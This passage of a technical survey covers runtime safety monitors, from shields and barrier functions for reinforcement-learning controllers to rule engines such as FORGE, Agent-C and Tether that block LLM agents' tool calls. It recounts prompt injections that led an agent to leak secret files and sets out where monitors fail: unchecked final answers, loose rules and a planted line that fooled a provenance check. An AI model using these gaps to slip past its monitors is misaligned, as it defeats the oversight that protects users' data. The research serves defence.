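The shield overrides any choice that could lead out of those 33 states. When the valve is free to change, the shield allows the following choices.

| Level | Valve now closed | Valve now open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Must open | Must stay open |
| 2 | Either | Must stay open |
| 3–5 | Either | Either |
| 6–7 | Must stay closed | Either |
| 8–9 | Must stay closed | Must close |

So the valve may open only at level 5 or below and close only at level 3 or above. If it opens at level 6, it must stay open for a second step. The level can reach at most 8 after the first step, which is safe, but it can reach 10 after the second and overflow. A monitor that checked only one step ahead would allow the valve to open at level 6 and then have no way to prevent the overflow.

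The original tank holds 100 litres, and its valve must keep each setting for three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace unsafe choices. Replacement works with any agent, including one that has finished learning. But the agent may never learn to avoid the actions the shield replaces, so the shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

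"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" reports a test in which agents learned to drive a simulated car around a block. The unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. Another test used a robot in a grid with walls and bombs. When it was trained with large penalties instead of a shield, it never reached the maximum reward that the other robots reached.

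In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) report a similar advantage in a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. Over five runs, the unshielded agent failed to learn to escape, and the number of catches kept rising. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, presumably because it only had to learn the route. But shielding does not always speed up learning. In the video game *Seaquest*, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield prevented violations but left the agent's performance unchanged.

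### Allowing a small risk

In many settings no action is completely safe. A drone in gusty wind always has some chance of hitting a building. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore uses a model with probabilities, which it applies to the video game *Pac-Man* and to a warehouse, looking 10 steps ahead. The shield calculates the risk of taking action a in state s:

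risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and p(s′) is the probability of an accident within the remaining steps if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. If an action has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a state with a 20 per cent accident risk, and otherwise leads to a state with no accident risk, its risk is 2 per cent. A shield with a 5 per cent threshold allows this action, but one with a 1 per cent threshold does not.

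*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) tested a shield with several thresholds on a simulated delivery drone. The wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone off course in each grid cell, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings where the risk of collision was relatively high. With a threshold of 3 or 5 per cent, it still flew through the gap but kept slightly further from the buildings, and it learned faster and earned more reward than without a shield. With a threshold of zero, it had the fewest collisions but flew all the way around a building and earned less reward.

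The threshold does not limit the risk of a whole mission. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that chooses, at each of four steps, between a safe action and a risky one with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. A shield with a 10 per cent threshold allows the risky action every time, since the agent could choose only safe actions afterwards. If the agent takes the risky action at all four steps, the total chance of disaster is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 34 per cent. A shield could instead count the risk already taken, but this is harder to compute and tends to be more restrictive. *ProSh* (2025) includes risk in the state. It needs no model in advance, but its guarantee depends on how accurately a learned component estimates risk.

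### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex design pairs an unverified, high-performance controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A decision module switches to the backup when the main controller's actions may become unsafe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup does not need to do the main controller's job. A delivery drone's backup, for example, might only need to land the drone.

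*Learning When to Act* (2026) gives a concrete switching rule. At each step it predicts a critical quantity q, such as an angle of tilt, from its current value, speed and acceleration:

predicted q = q + τ · speed + ½τ² · acceleration

where τ is the time until the next step. Suppose a pole leans 4 degrees, is falling at 20 degrees per second and is accelerating at 100 degrees per second squared. After 0.1 seconds it will lean 6.5 degrees. If the threshold is 6 degrees, the backup takes over now. The threshold must be below the angle at which the backup needs the motor's full force, because beyond that angle the backup may be too weak to recover. The accompanying proof covers only a simplified, linear version of the physics.

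In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the network when it is safe and retrains the network to make fewer unsafe choices. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup in advance and checks its commands during operation instead. This lets neural networks control groups of F-16 aircraft with a proof that the aircraft never collide, even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

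Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, applies the same principle to a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The system predicted a collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such a system doesn't depend on how the pilot or main controller makes decisions, so engineers can replace the controller without verifying the safety system again.

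### Control barrier functions

A sudden switch to a backup can interrupt a task that needed only a small correction. A control barrier function allows gentler intervention. It is a function h of the machine's state x that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. If the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, every action must satisfy

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

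The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α(h) is zero when h is zero and grows with h. Far inside the safe region, h may fall quickly, but it must fall more slowly as it nears zero, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A safety filter picks the action closest to the network's choice that satisfies the inequality. Finding that action means solving a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly and that *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) uses.

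Suppose a cart rolls towards a wall and can change its speed instantly. Let h be the distance to the wall in metres and let α(h) = h. The inequality then requires the speed in metres per second to be no greater than the distance in metres. If the network outputs a speed of 5 metres per second, the filter does nothing until the cart is 5 metres from the wall. At 3 metres, it limits the speed to 3 metres per second.

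Real vehicles need time to brake. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit it yet but can no longer avoid it. A valid h must therefore subtract the braking distance from the distance to the wall. For complicated machines with limited controls, finding a suitable h is often the hardest part.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid this difficulty by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. A state counts as safe if the manoeuvre would bring the aircraft back to normal flight without breaking any limits. As the aircraft approaches the edge of this safe region, the system gradually mixes the backup's commands into the pilot's. The team tested it on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on g-force, altitude and position. The system kept the aircraft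 within every limit, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This is strong evidence that the method works on a real, fast aircraft, but a human was flying, and a learned controller might push against the limits in ways that a test pilot would not.

A filter that keeps a machine safe can also prevent it from finishing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) starts with controllers that would always reach their target without a filter. With one added, some systems come to rest elsewhere, circle forever or move away without limit. For example, a robot might stop in front of an obstacle because its controller keeps steering straight at the target on the other side.

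### Monitors with a machine-checked proof

In a hybrid system, a computer makes decisions at intervals while the machine it controls moves continuously. Shields that list every state have to divide positions and speeds into a limited number of steps, which loses precision. ModelPlex, a method Platzer recommends for learned controllers, instead derives a monitor from a formula that people have proved safe with a theorem prover.

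Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain this with a train that must stop before point e. The train is at position x with speed v. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and it makes a new decision at least every T seconds. It may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The terms after x are the distance the train covers while accelerating for T seconds and the distance it then needs to brake. At 20 metres per second, with A and B both 1 metre per second squared and T equal to 1 second, these add up to 241 metres. If less track remains, the monitor replaces acceleration with braking. The proof shows that the train can stop in time at the start and still can after every permitted decision. It therefore covers every position and speed, for any length of journey.

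A fixed monitor's limits have to be set for the worst case of anything unknown, such as the slope of the track. Feng and colleagues' adaptive shield measures the train's actual acceleration and relaxes its limits as its estimate of the slope improves. Since measurements contain errors, the guarantee allows a small probability of failure, such as one in 10 million per journey. The team compared the two kinds of shield with unshielded agents in simulations, and neither shield allowed a crash.

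| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in testing, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Train, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0 |
| Train, smoother tracks | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
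| Aircraft avoiding another | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

The numbers are averages from 10,000 steps of testing. The fixed shield reduced the reward for the trains and the aircraft by 33 to 42 per cent, while the adaptive shield reduced it much less. The fixed shield made the robot's task impossible because it could not use the robot's observations to locate the bridge, so it always blocked the robot from crossing.

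The simulations were designed to satisfy the shields' assumptions, so the absence of crashes shows that the method works as the theory predicts, but not that the assumptions would hold for a real train. The proofs took little effort. Of the 32 statements the team had to prove, 27 needed almost no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

### Wrong models and misleading sensors

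All these guarantees hold only if the model is right. If the tank's inflow can reach 3 units per step instead of 2, the shield would still allow the valve to open at level 5, which can raise the level to 8 and then to 11. In Alshiekh and colleagues' method, the shield would also stop blocking anything after the jump from 5 to 8, because the method treats any observation that contradicts the model as a permanent win for the shield. An engineer could add an alarm or a fallback for this situation, but the proof would not cover it.

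Knowing exactly how the environment behaves is a requirement "seldom met in practice", according to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its shields use a range for each probability and guard against the worst value in that range. A program estimates the ranges from samples of the environment's behaviour, so the shield is safe with high confidence rather than certainty. More samples give narrower ranges, which let the agent earn more reward. Someone still has to decide which features of the environment to model.

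A shield with a correct model can still fail if its sensor readings are wrong. If the tank's gauge shows 5 when the true level is 6, the shield will allow the valve to open and the tank may overflow. An engineer who knows that the gauge is never off by more than 1 unit can tighten the rule to allow opening only at readings of 4 or below. But if the gauge can be off by 3 units, no action is certain to be safe at a reading of 4, because the true level could be 1, where a closed valve must open, or 7, where it must stay closed.

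This problem is worse for cameras. A shield can keep a drone away from every obstacle on its map, but Könighofer and colleagues note that it cannot ensure a vision system has classified an object correctly. In the *Seaquest* experiment, the network saw only the screen, while the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need reliable instruments for all three. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) accounts for noisy readings by adjusting the agent's choices according to how likely each action is to be safe, instead of only allowing or forbidding it. This requires a good estimate of how unreliable the sensors are.

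### Too many states, too many blocked actions

The time needed to compute a worst-case shield grows in proportion to the size of the model, but the model can become enormous. A drone in a space of 100 by 100 by 20 cells has 200,000 possible positions. Two drones have 40 billion combinations of positions, and three have 8 × 10<sup>15</sup>. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best methods can handle billions of states. Engineers can leave out features that don't affect safety, such as a package's destination, but they cannot leave out the other drones. Pranger and Könighofer say that their tool, Tempest, is still limited to small state spaces because it stores every state separately.

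Shields can also block so much that the agent learns poorly or learns the wrong thing. Platzer warns that a learning car with an excessive safety net might always accelerate at full speed and leave the braking to the monitor, which would keep it safe without teaching it to drive. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that shields commonly replace a blocked action with a random safe one or a fixed fallback, without considering the effect on later reward. Their shield simulates several safe options before choosing one, and in grid worlds even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best path.

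Some of these methods are used much more than others. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors with backup controllers or safety filters as the emerging standard for real autonomous machines. Pranger and Könighofer find that researchers have rarely applied computed shields, partly because building the model takes expertise that most of them lack. An aircraft's designers already have a good model of how it flies and a known manoeuvre for getting out of trouble, but few other settings have both. A rule such as "no payment before approval" is easier to enforce on an AI agent that works with software, because enforcing it requires only a reliable record of events.

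## Logic rules that block an AI agent's actions

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as programs that read a file, send an email or cancel a booking. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and other software runs the tool. A runtime monitor can intervene between these two steps. The monitor needs only a record of events and a set of rules, which people usually write by hand, whereas a drone's shield needs a model of physics.

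### From a proposed call to a verdict

Suppose a shop's agent proposes to refund order 17 to a gift card. The monitor holds the call and records it as facts: the tool is "refund", the order is 17, the destination is a gift card, and the agent is working for a particular customer. It adds facts from earlier in the conversation, such as that the customer has logged in, and facts from the shop's database, such as how the customer originally paid. A rule engine then applies the rules to these facts. If they imply a refusal, the refund tool doesn't run, and the model receives the reason and can try something else. Otherwise the tool runs, and the monitor adds its result to the record.

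AgentSpec, from 2025, is an early example of this design. Each of its rules combines a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if an agent tries to cancel a flight (the trigger) and the ticket is non-refundable (the condition), a rule could reject the call (the response).

A simpler approach is to put the rules in the model's prompt and trust the model to follow them. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. The agent had to summarise a document that contained a prompt injection, an instruction an outsider has planted in text the agent will read. The injection was disguised as a compliance audit. Although the prompt forbade leaks, the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to an outside address in all five runs. With the researchers' monitor, FORGE,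 no secret left the system in any run, although the model still tried to email the outside address. The agent also completed a legitimate email task in every run.

### Rules about one call and rules about history

Some rules concern only the call itself. For example, FORGE's airline rules allow at most five passengers per booking, which the monitor can check by counting the names in the call. Many other rules depend on what happened earlier.

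In one test of FORGE, a coding agent could publish its work only if a security scan had passed since its last edit. The agent added a search function with a flaw that would have let outsiders tamper with database queries. Its own tests passed, so it tried to publish, but the monitor blocked it because no scan had followed the edit. The agent then ran the scan, which found the flaw. After repairing the code and scanning it again, the agent published it. The publishing command was the same both times, so a rule that checked only the command would have allowed both attempts or blocked both.

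### How "untrusted" and "secret" spread to an email

FORGE's rules are in Datalog. In the main example from Palumbo and colleagues, an agent must not send an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted text and secret data. This takes five rules:

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
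Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line labels every untrusted input as tainted, and the second extends that label to any event that depends on a tainted one. The next two lines do the same for secrets, and the last blocks any external message that has both labels.

Suppose the agent reads a document from an outside vendor and a secret file, writes a draft, and proposes to email the draft to the vendor. The monitor records these facts:

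```
UntrustedInput(vendor_doc).     DependsOn(draft, vendor_doc).
SensitiveInput(secret_file).    DependsOn(draft, secret_file).
ExternalSend(email).            DependsOn(email, draft).
```

The first rule marks the vendor's document as tainted. The second rule then marks the draft as tainted because it depends on that document, and the email as tainted because it depends on the draft. The label "secret" passes from the secret file to the draft and then to the email in the same way. All three conditions of the last rule now hold, so the monitor blocks the email.

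In another run, the agent reads only a public press release, drafts a summary and emails it to the vendor. The email depends on the draft and the draft on the press release, but no fact labels the press release untrusted or secret. The email therefore gets neither label, the rules do not derive Deny, and the email is sent.

The same rules work if the secret passes through twenty drafts instead of one, because the second and fourth rules apply as often as necessary. Datalog is guaranteed to finish, which is useful because the tool call cannot run until the check is done. However, if the agent reads only the secret file and emails it to an outsider by mistake, the email is not tainted, so these rules let it through. Blocking it would take another rule.

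The harder problem is deciding what depends on what. FORGE can't determine which document each sentence of a draft came from, so it treats every message from the model as dependent on everything in the conversation that the model received. Extra dependencies only make the monitor stricter, while a missing one could let the agent leak a secret. But once the agent has read both the vendor's document and the secret file, the monitor blocks even harmless messages to the vendor, such as a thank-you note.

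More detailed rules can avoid some of these refusals by tracing where each argument of a call came from. An agent that has read an untrusted web page may still pay a bill if the account number came from the user's own request. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the monitor uses the file listing to work out which file that is and blocks the deletion of any other.

### Rules about order and time

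*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of an agent's calls. Under one of its rules for a shop, the agent may open an order only after looking up the customer who owns it by email. Agent-C uses an SMT solver to check whether some completed run could include the calls so far and the proposed call while satisfying all the rules. If the agent tries to open an order before looking up the customer, no later action can fix the violation, so the solver finds no solution and Agent-C discards the call.

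Enforcement is weaker for rules that require a later call, because the agent may still make that call. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C can detect a violation only when the agent tries to finish with a file still open. It then ends the run with an error, but it cannot make the model close the file.

Agent-C checks tool calls while the model is still generating its output. If a call breaks a rule, Agent-C can delete that call from an open-weight model's output and let the model continue from there. It has to send the whole prompt again if the model is a commercial one accessed online. In a test with the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, deleting and continuing used 40 to 54 per cent fewer output tokens than starting again.

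VIGIL, from Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, is intended for agents that use "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools, often from other companies. Its central example is software for a self-driving car. One skill estimates how the camera has moved, and another uses the estimate to pick out moving objects. The rule is:

always: if x requires validation and a skill uses x, then something validated x earlier.

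In one recorded run, nothing validated the motion estimate, but the final output still passed its format check, so each step looked normal on its own. VIGIL detects the missing validation because its rule covers any intermediate result, whichever skill produced it. Since the record of a run is finite, the rule can be expanded into a finite list of conditions for an SMT solver to check, and the solver also identifies the call that broke the rule. VIGIL translates its rules from the skills' ordinary-language documentation, which can introduce errors.

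None of these rules includes a time limit. Datalog has no built-in notion of time, and Palumbo and colleagues list support for it as a future extension. Metric first-order temporal logic has time limits and variables, so it can express a rule such as "every transfer to a payee needs consent for that payee from the past 24 hours". Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this logic with an existing program called MonPoly. They gave it recorded tool calls from published security benchmarks to see which runs it would flag, and did not run any agents themselves.

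### Engines with machine-checked proofs

A rule engine is part of the trusted base, so a bug in it could let a forbidden call through. Cedar, Amazon's language for access permissions, reduces this risk because its evaluation algorithm comes with a formal proof. Cedar decides each request from facts such as who is asking, which groups they belong to and what they want to use. It keeps no history, so to enforce the email rule, other software would have to work out the labels and supply them with each request.

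Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) keeps a history of the agent's actions and also has proofs. It is built in the proof assistant Lean for agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a secret inventory over it, and then tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and refuses the second because the copying transferred the label "sensitive" from the inventory to the report.

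A short command can start a script that does almost anything, so Tether checks what a command does when run instead of predicting its effects from the text. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system, monitors its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. From this activity it infers simple actions such as "copy" and "upload" and checks them against the rules. If the rules allow every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

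Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24 rules for runs of any length. One is that data labelled "secret" never leaves the local machines. Such proofs are valuable because the rules interact, and a person reading them could easily miss a loophole. But the proofs cover only sequences of the simple actions and assume that Tether has inferred those actions correctly. The researchers tested the inference with random workflows and with an AI agent that tried to get around the monitor. An early version failed in 40 per cent of the agent's tasks. After the researchers fixed the bugs they found, the failure rate fell to zero.

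### What the rules blocked and what they cost

The table gives one main result for each system. The tests differ too much for a ranking.

| System | Test | Unsafe behaviour | Legitimate work | Who wrote the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, tracing arguments | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5% | The researchers |
| Agent-C | τ-bench shop, Qwen3-32B | Runs that broke a rule fell from 62.3% to 0% | Tasks completed rose from 25.5% to 53.3% | The researchers |
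| AgentSpec | τ-bench shop, Qwen3-32B | Runs that broke a rule fell from 62.3% to 15.9% | Tasks completed rose from 25.5% to 37.4% | Agent-C's researchers |
| VIGIL | 152 labelled runs | Detected 95.8% of violations | Flagged fewer than 10% of compliant runs | VIGIL, from the skills' documentation |
| Tether | Two coding benchmarks | Blocked all 344 attacks in scope | Blocked 4.7% of harmless runs | The researchers, with a language model |
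| MonPoly | AgentDojo recordings, GPT-4o | Flagged 70.1% of successful attacks | Flagged 29.3% of harmless runs | The researchers |

FORGE's result on AgentDojo is the clearest example of strict rules preventing legitimate work. In this benchmark, agents do banking, travel and office tasks while exposed to planted instructions meant to divert them. Every agent in the comparison also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results. FORGE's rules stopped nearly all the attacks that succeeded despite the reminder, but the agent also failed about a quarter of the legitimate tasks it would otherwise have completed. Agents completed far fewer tasks, only 33.2 per cent, under rules that refused any consequential action after the agent had read untrusted text. With a much cruder defence, in which a language model decides in advance which tools the task needs, 3.1 per cent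 of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 73.4 per cent of tasks. That defence might suit many users better.

Agent-C gets a perfect score because it discards every call that breaks its rules, so the score shows that the software works as designed but not whether the rules are the right ones. Kamath and colleagues count a task as complete only if the agent broke no rule on the way, so the rise in completed tasks may partly reflect fewer broken rules. Completion rose less with stronger models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 76.5 to 80.5 per cent in the shop. But when simulated customers deliberately asked for forbidden actions, that model did the harm they wanted in 29.4 per cent of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C, 38.7 against 35.8 per cent, though it failed to enforce some of the restrictions on cancelling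 flights.

The 344 attacks used to test Tether include only runs in which it could observe and interpret every action. Sistla and colleagues also refined its rules on runs from the same benchmarks, so its false-alarm rate may be higher than 4.7 per cent on other work. They also tested Claude Code's Auto Mode on the same runs. In this mode, a language model reviews each command. Auto Mode caught 91.6 per cent of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7 per cent of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave the reviewing model Tether's rules, its false-alarm rate fell to 3.5 per cent, lower than Tether's, but it missed 37 attacks.

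MonPoly raised many false alarms because Kekatos and colleagues used general rules, such as requiring approval before any payment, but AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals. Every payment therefore broke the rule, and MonPoly flagged 79.2 per cent of the harmless banking runs. The researchers also tested MonPoly on STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that combine calls which look harmless one by one. It flagged 347. Two other monitoring programs, one with a machine-checked proof, flagged the same 347, so a bug in MonPoly is unlikely to explain the misses.

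Evaluating the rules takes little time. FORGE's median check took less than a millisecond in its customer-service tests, where total running time rose by less than 7 per cent. On AgentDojo, FORGE lengthened the average run from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds, partly because the model had to try again after a refusal. Agent-C lengthened the average customer-service task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds, and AgentSpec lengthened it to 409. Tether's method of watching the operating system slowed its experiments, and its developers suggest replacing it with a faster one.

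### When a refusal helps the agent finish

A monitor can also raise the number of tasks an agent completes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline part of τ²-bench, where an agent books, changes and cancels flights for simulated customers. Some of the tools carry out any properly formed request, including cancellations that airline policy forbids. The tool reports no error and the agent may report success, but the database is wrong and the task has failed. Failures of this kind accounted for 78 per cent of all failures by gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

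Reddy and colleagues added four gates, short fixed programs that compare a proposed change with the database and block it if it breaks a rule. The share of successful runs rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a larger repeat of the experiment showed almost the same gain. The share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 per cent. In one task, a customer lies about the circumstances of a booking to get a cancellation. The agent passed this task in 16 of 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them, because the gate uses the database record instead of the customer's account.

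Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which refused 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate refused 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. A fixed program always gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. A refusal also doesn't ensure that the agent recovers. On one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

The gates brought no improvement in the shop part of the benchmark, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes. FORGE also helped less there. Averaged over three models, it raised success from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent for the airline but only from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent for the shop.

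With the stronger model gpt-5.2, the gates raised the success rate on the airline tasks from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent. Reddy and colleagues call this result only suggestive because they did not repeat the test, but Palumbo and colleagues tested the same model on the airline tasks with their own rules, and its success rate rose from 63.0 to 77.5 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed a forbidden call in only 2 of the 50 tasks, and its score hardly changed. The benefit therefore depends on how often a model breaks the rules, and it may shrink as models improve.

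Both teams based their rules on the benchmark's policy and tested them on its tasks, so a new set of tasks would be a fairer test. Part of the gain may come from the explanation the agent receives with each refusal. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether a firmer reminder in the prompt would work as well, though it could hardly help an agent whose customer has lied to it. The gain in completed tasks is also relevant to whether safety tools of this kind make AI more capable.

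### What a monitor misses

FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. Somebody must also have written the right rules.

Some actions never reach the monitor. FORGE checks tool calls but not the agent's final answer to the user. In one AgentDojo task, the planted text asks the agent to recommend a certain hotel, which it can do without calling any tool. With the reminder in place, every successful attack on FORGE came from this task. VIGIL monitors the call that starts a script but not what the script does. Tether observes much more of a script's activity by monitoring the operating system, but it can't follow data through databases or background programs, so its only safe option is to block them altogether.

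Rules are also easy to leave out or to write too loosely. The airline's policy limits the agent to one tool call at a time. FORGE's rules omit this limit, and the agents broke it in about a third of the turns in which they used tools. One of FORGE's airline rules requires the customer's confirmation before a change, but accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation. A customer's "yes" to one booking could therefore count as consent to another. Some harm, such as a malicious change to a file that the agent is allowed to edit, leaves no pattern for a rule to match. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28 per cent of runs on one of their benchmarks and 22 per cent on the other require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. A rule can use a language model to make that judgement, as some of FORGE's privacy rules do, but the result is then no longer certain.

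The record that a monitor checks may be wrong. MonPoly's input came from a program that sorted tool calls by the words in their names. This program mistook some Slack tools for approvals because their names contained the letters "ack". Correcting this and a similar mistake raised the share of successful attacks that MonPoly flagged from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent.

Outsiders can also influence what goes into the record. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules that depend on where a value, such as a payee's details, came from. A single planted line defeated a simple version of the check in 94 to 99 per cent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They then tied each value to the specific lookup that returned it, which stopped the attack they had tested. The monitor caught as many other attacks as before without raising more false alarms. FORGE's rule for publishing code similarly accepts a pass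 only from the scanner's own output, not from the agent's claim that the scan succeeded.

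## Planning languages as tests of a model's plans

A monitor on tool calls checks each step as the agent proposes it, so it may stop the agent halfway through a job that could never have succeeded. If the model writes out its whole plan first, a program can test the plan before the agent acts. The test requires a description of what each action needs and what it changes, which planning languages provide.

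### Stepping through a plan

PDDL splits a problem into two files. The domain file lists the kinds of fact that can be true and describes the actions. The task file lists the objects, the goal and the facts that are true at the start. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false.

Suppose a hospital robot has to take a blood sample from the ward to the laboratory. The domain file describes its "move" action like this:

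```
(:action move
  :parameters   (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (robot-in ?from) (door-open ?from ?to))
  :effect       (and (robot-in ?to) (not (robot-in ?from))))
```

The words with question marks are blanks for room names. To move, the robot must be in the first room and the door between the rooms must be open. Afterwards the robot is in the second room, and "not" deletes the fact that it was in the first. At the start, the robot and the sample are in the ward, the robot's hand is empty and the door is closed. A language model proposes that the robot pick up the sample, move to the laboratory and then put down the sample.

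| Step | Preconditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up the sample | Robot in ward: true. Sample in ward: true. Hand empty: true. | The robot holds the sample, and its hand is no longer empty |
| 2. Move to the laboratory | Robot in ward: true. Door open: false. | The plan fails here |
| 3. Put down the sample | Not tested | |

VAL, the standard validator, steps through a plan in this way and then tests the goal. It dates from the 2002 planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. If a plan fails, VAL can also give advice on repairing it (Howey, Long and Fox, *VAL*, 2004). In this example, the advice would be to make "door-open" true before step 2. VAL doesn't work out which action would achieve that or what else the action would disturb. If the robot needs an empty hand to open the door, inserting "open the door" after step 1 causes a new failure, because the robot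 is already holding the sample. It has to open the door before picking up the sample.

The validator itself has to be trusted, and VAL is not ideal in this respect. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) points out that validators are attractive mainly because they should be much simpler than planners, but VAL implements complicated rules in C++ code that is hard to inspect for bugs. To address this, the paper presents a validator with a formal proof that it follows a short, readable definition of a valid plan.

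### LLM-Modulo

In 2023 and 2024, language models were poor planners. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports that on average about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems in Blocksworld, where a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions and objects with misleading ones, it solved 1 of 600. Renaming does not affect a conventional planner, so they concluded that the model was mostly retrieving plans from its training data.

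Asking the model to check its own work didn't help either. In graph colouring, where connected points need different colours, GPT-4 was no better at recognising a correct answer than at finding one. Its results got worse when it criticised its own answers, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed LLM-Modulo, a loop in which the language model only generates plans and other programs, called critics, check them. "Hard" critics such as VAL test correctness. "Soft" critics, which may themselves be language models, assess matters such as style. A controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the model writes another plan. The feedback can be just "try again", one error or a full list of errors. The loop ends when the plan passes every hard critic or the permitted number of rounds runs out.

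With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, success rose to 82 per cent in Blocksworld and 70 per cent in Logistics, a domain about deliveries by truck and aeroplane. With misleading names, success reached only about 10 per cent. However many bad plans the critic rejects, the loop succeeds only if the model eventually proposes a good one. The loop is therefore sound if its critics are sound, but its completeness depends on the model.

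*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the loop on four scheduling tasks with a limit of 10 rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries with a budget | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
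| Trips through several cities | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Finding a free slot in calendars | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

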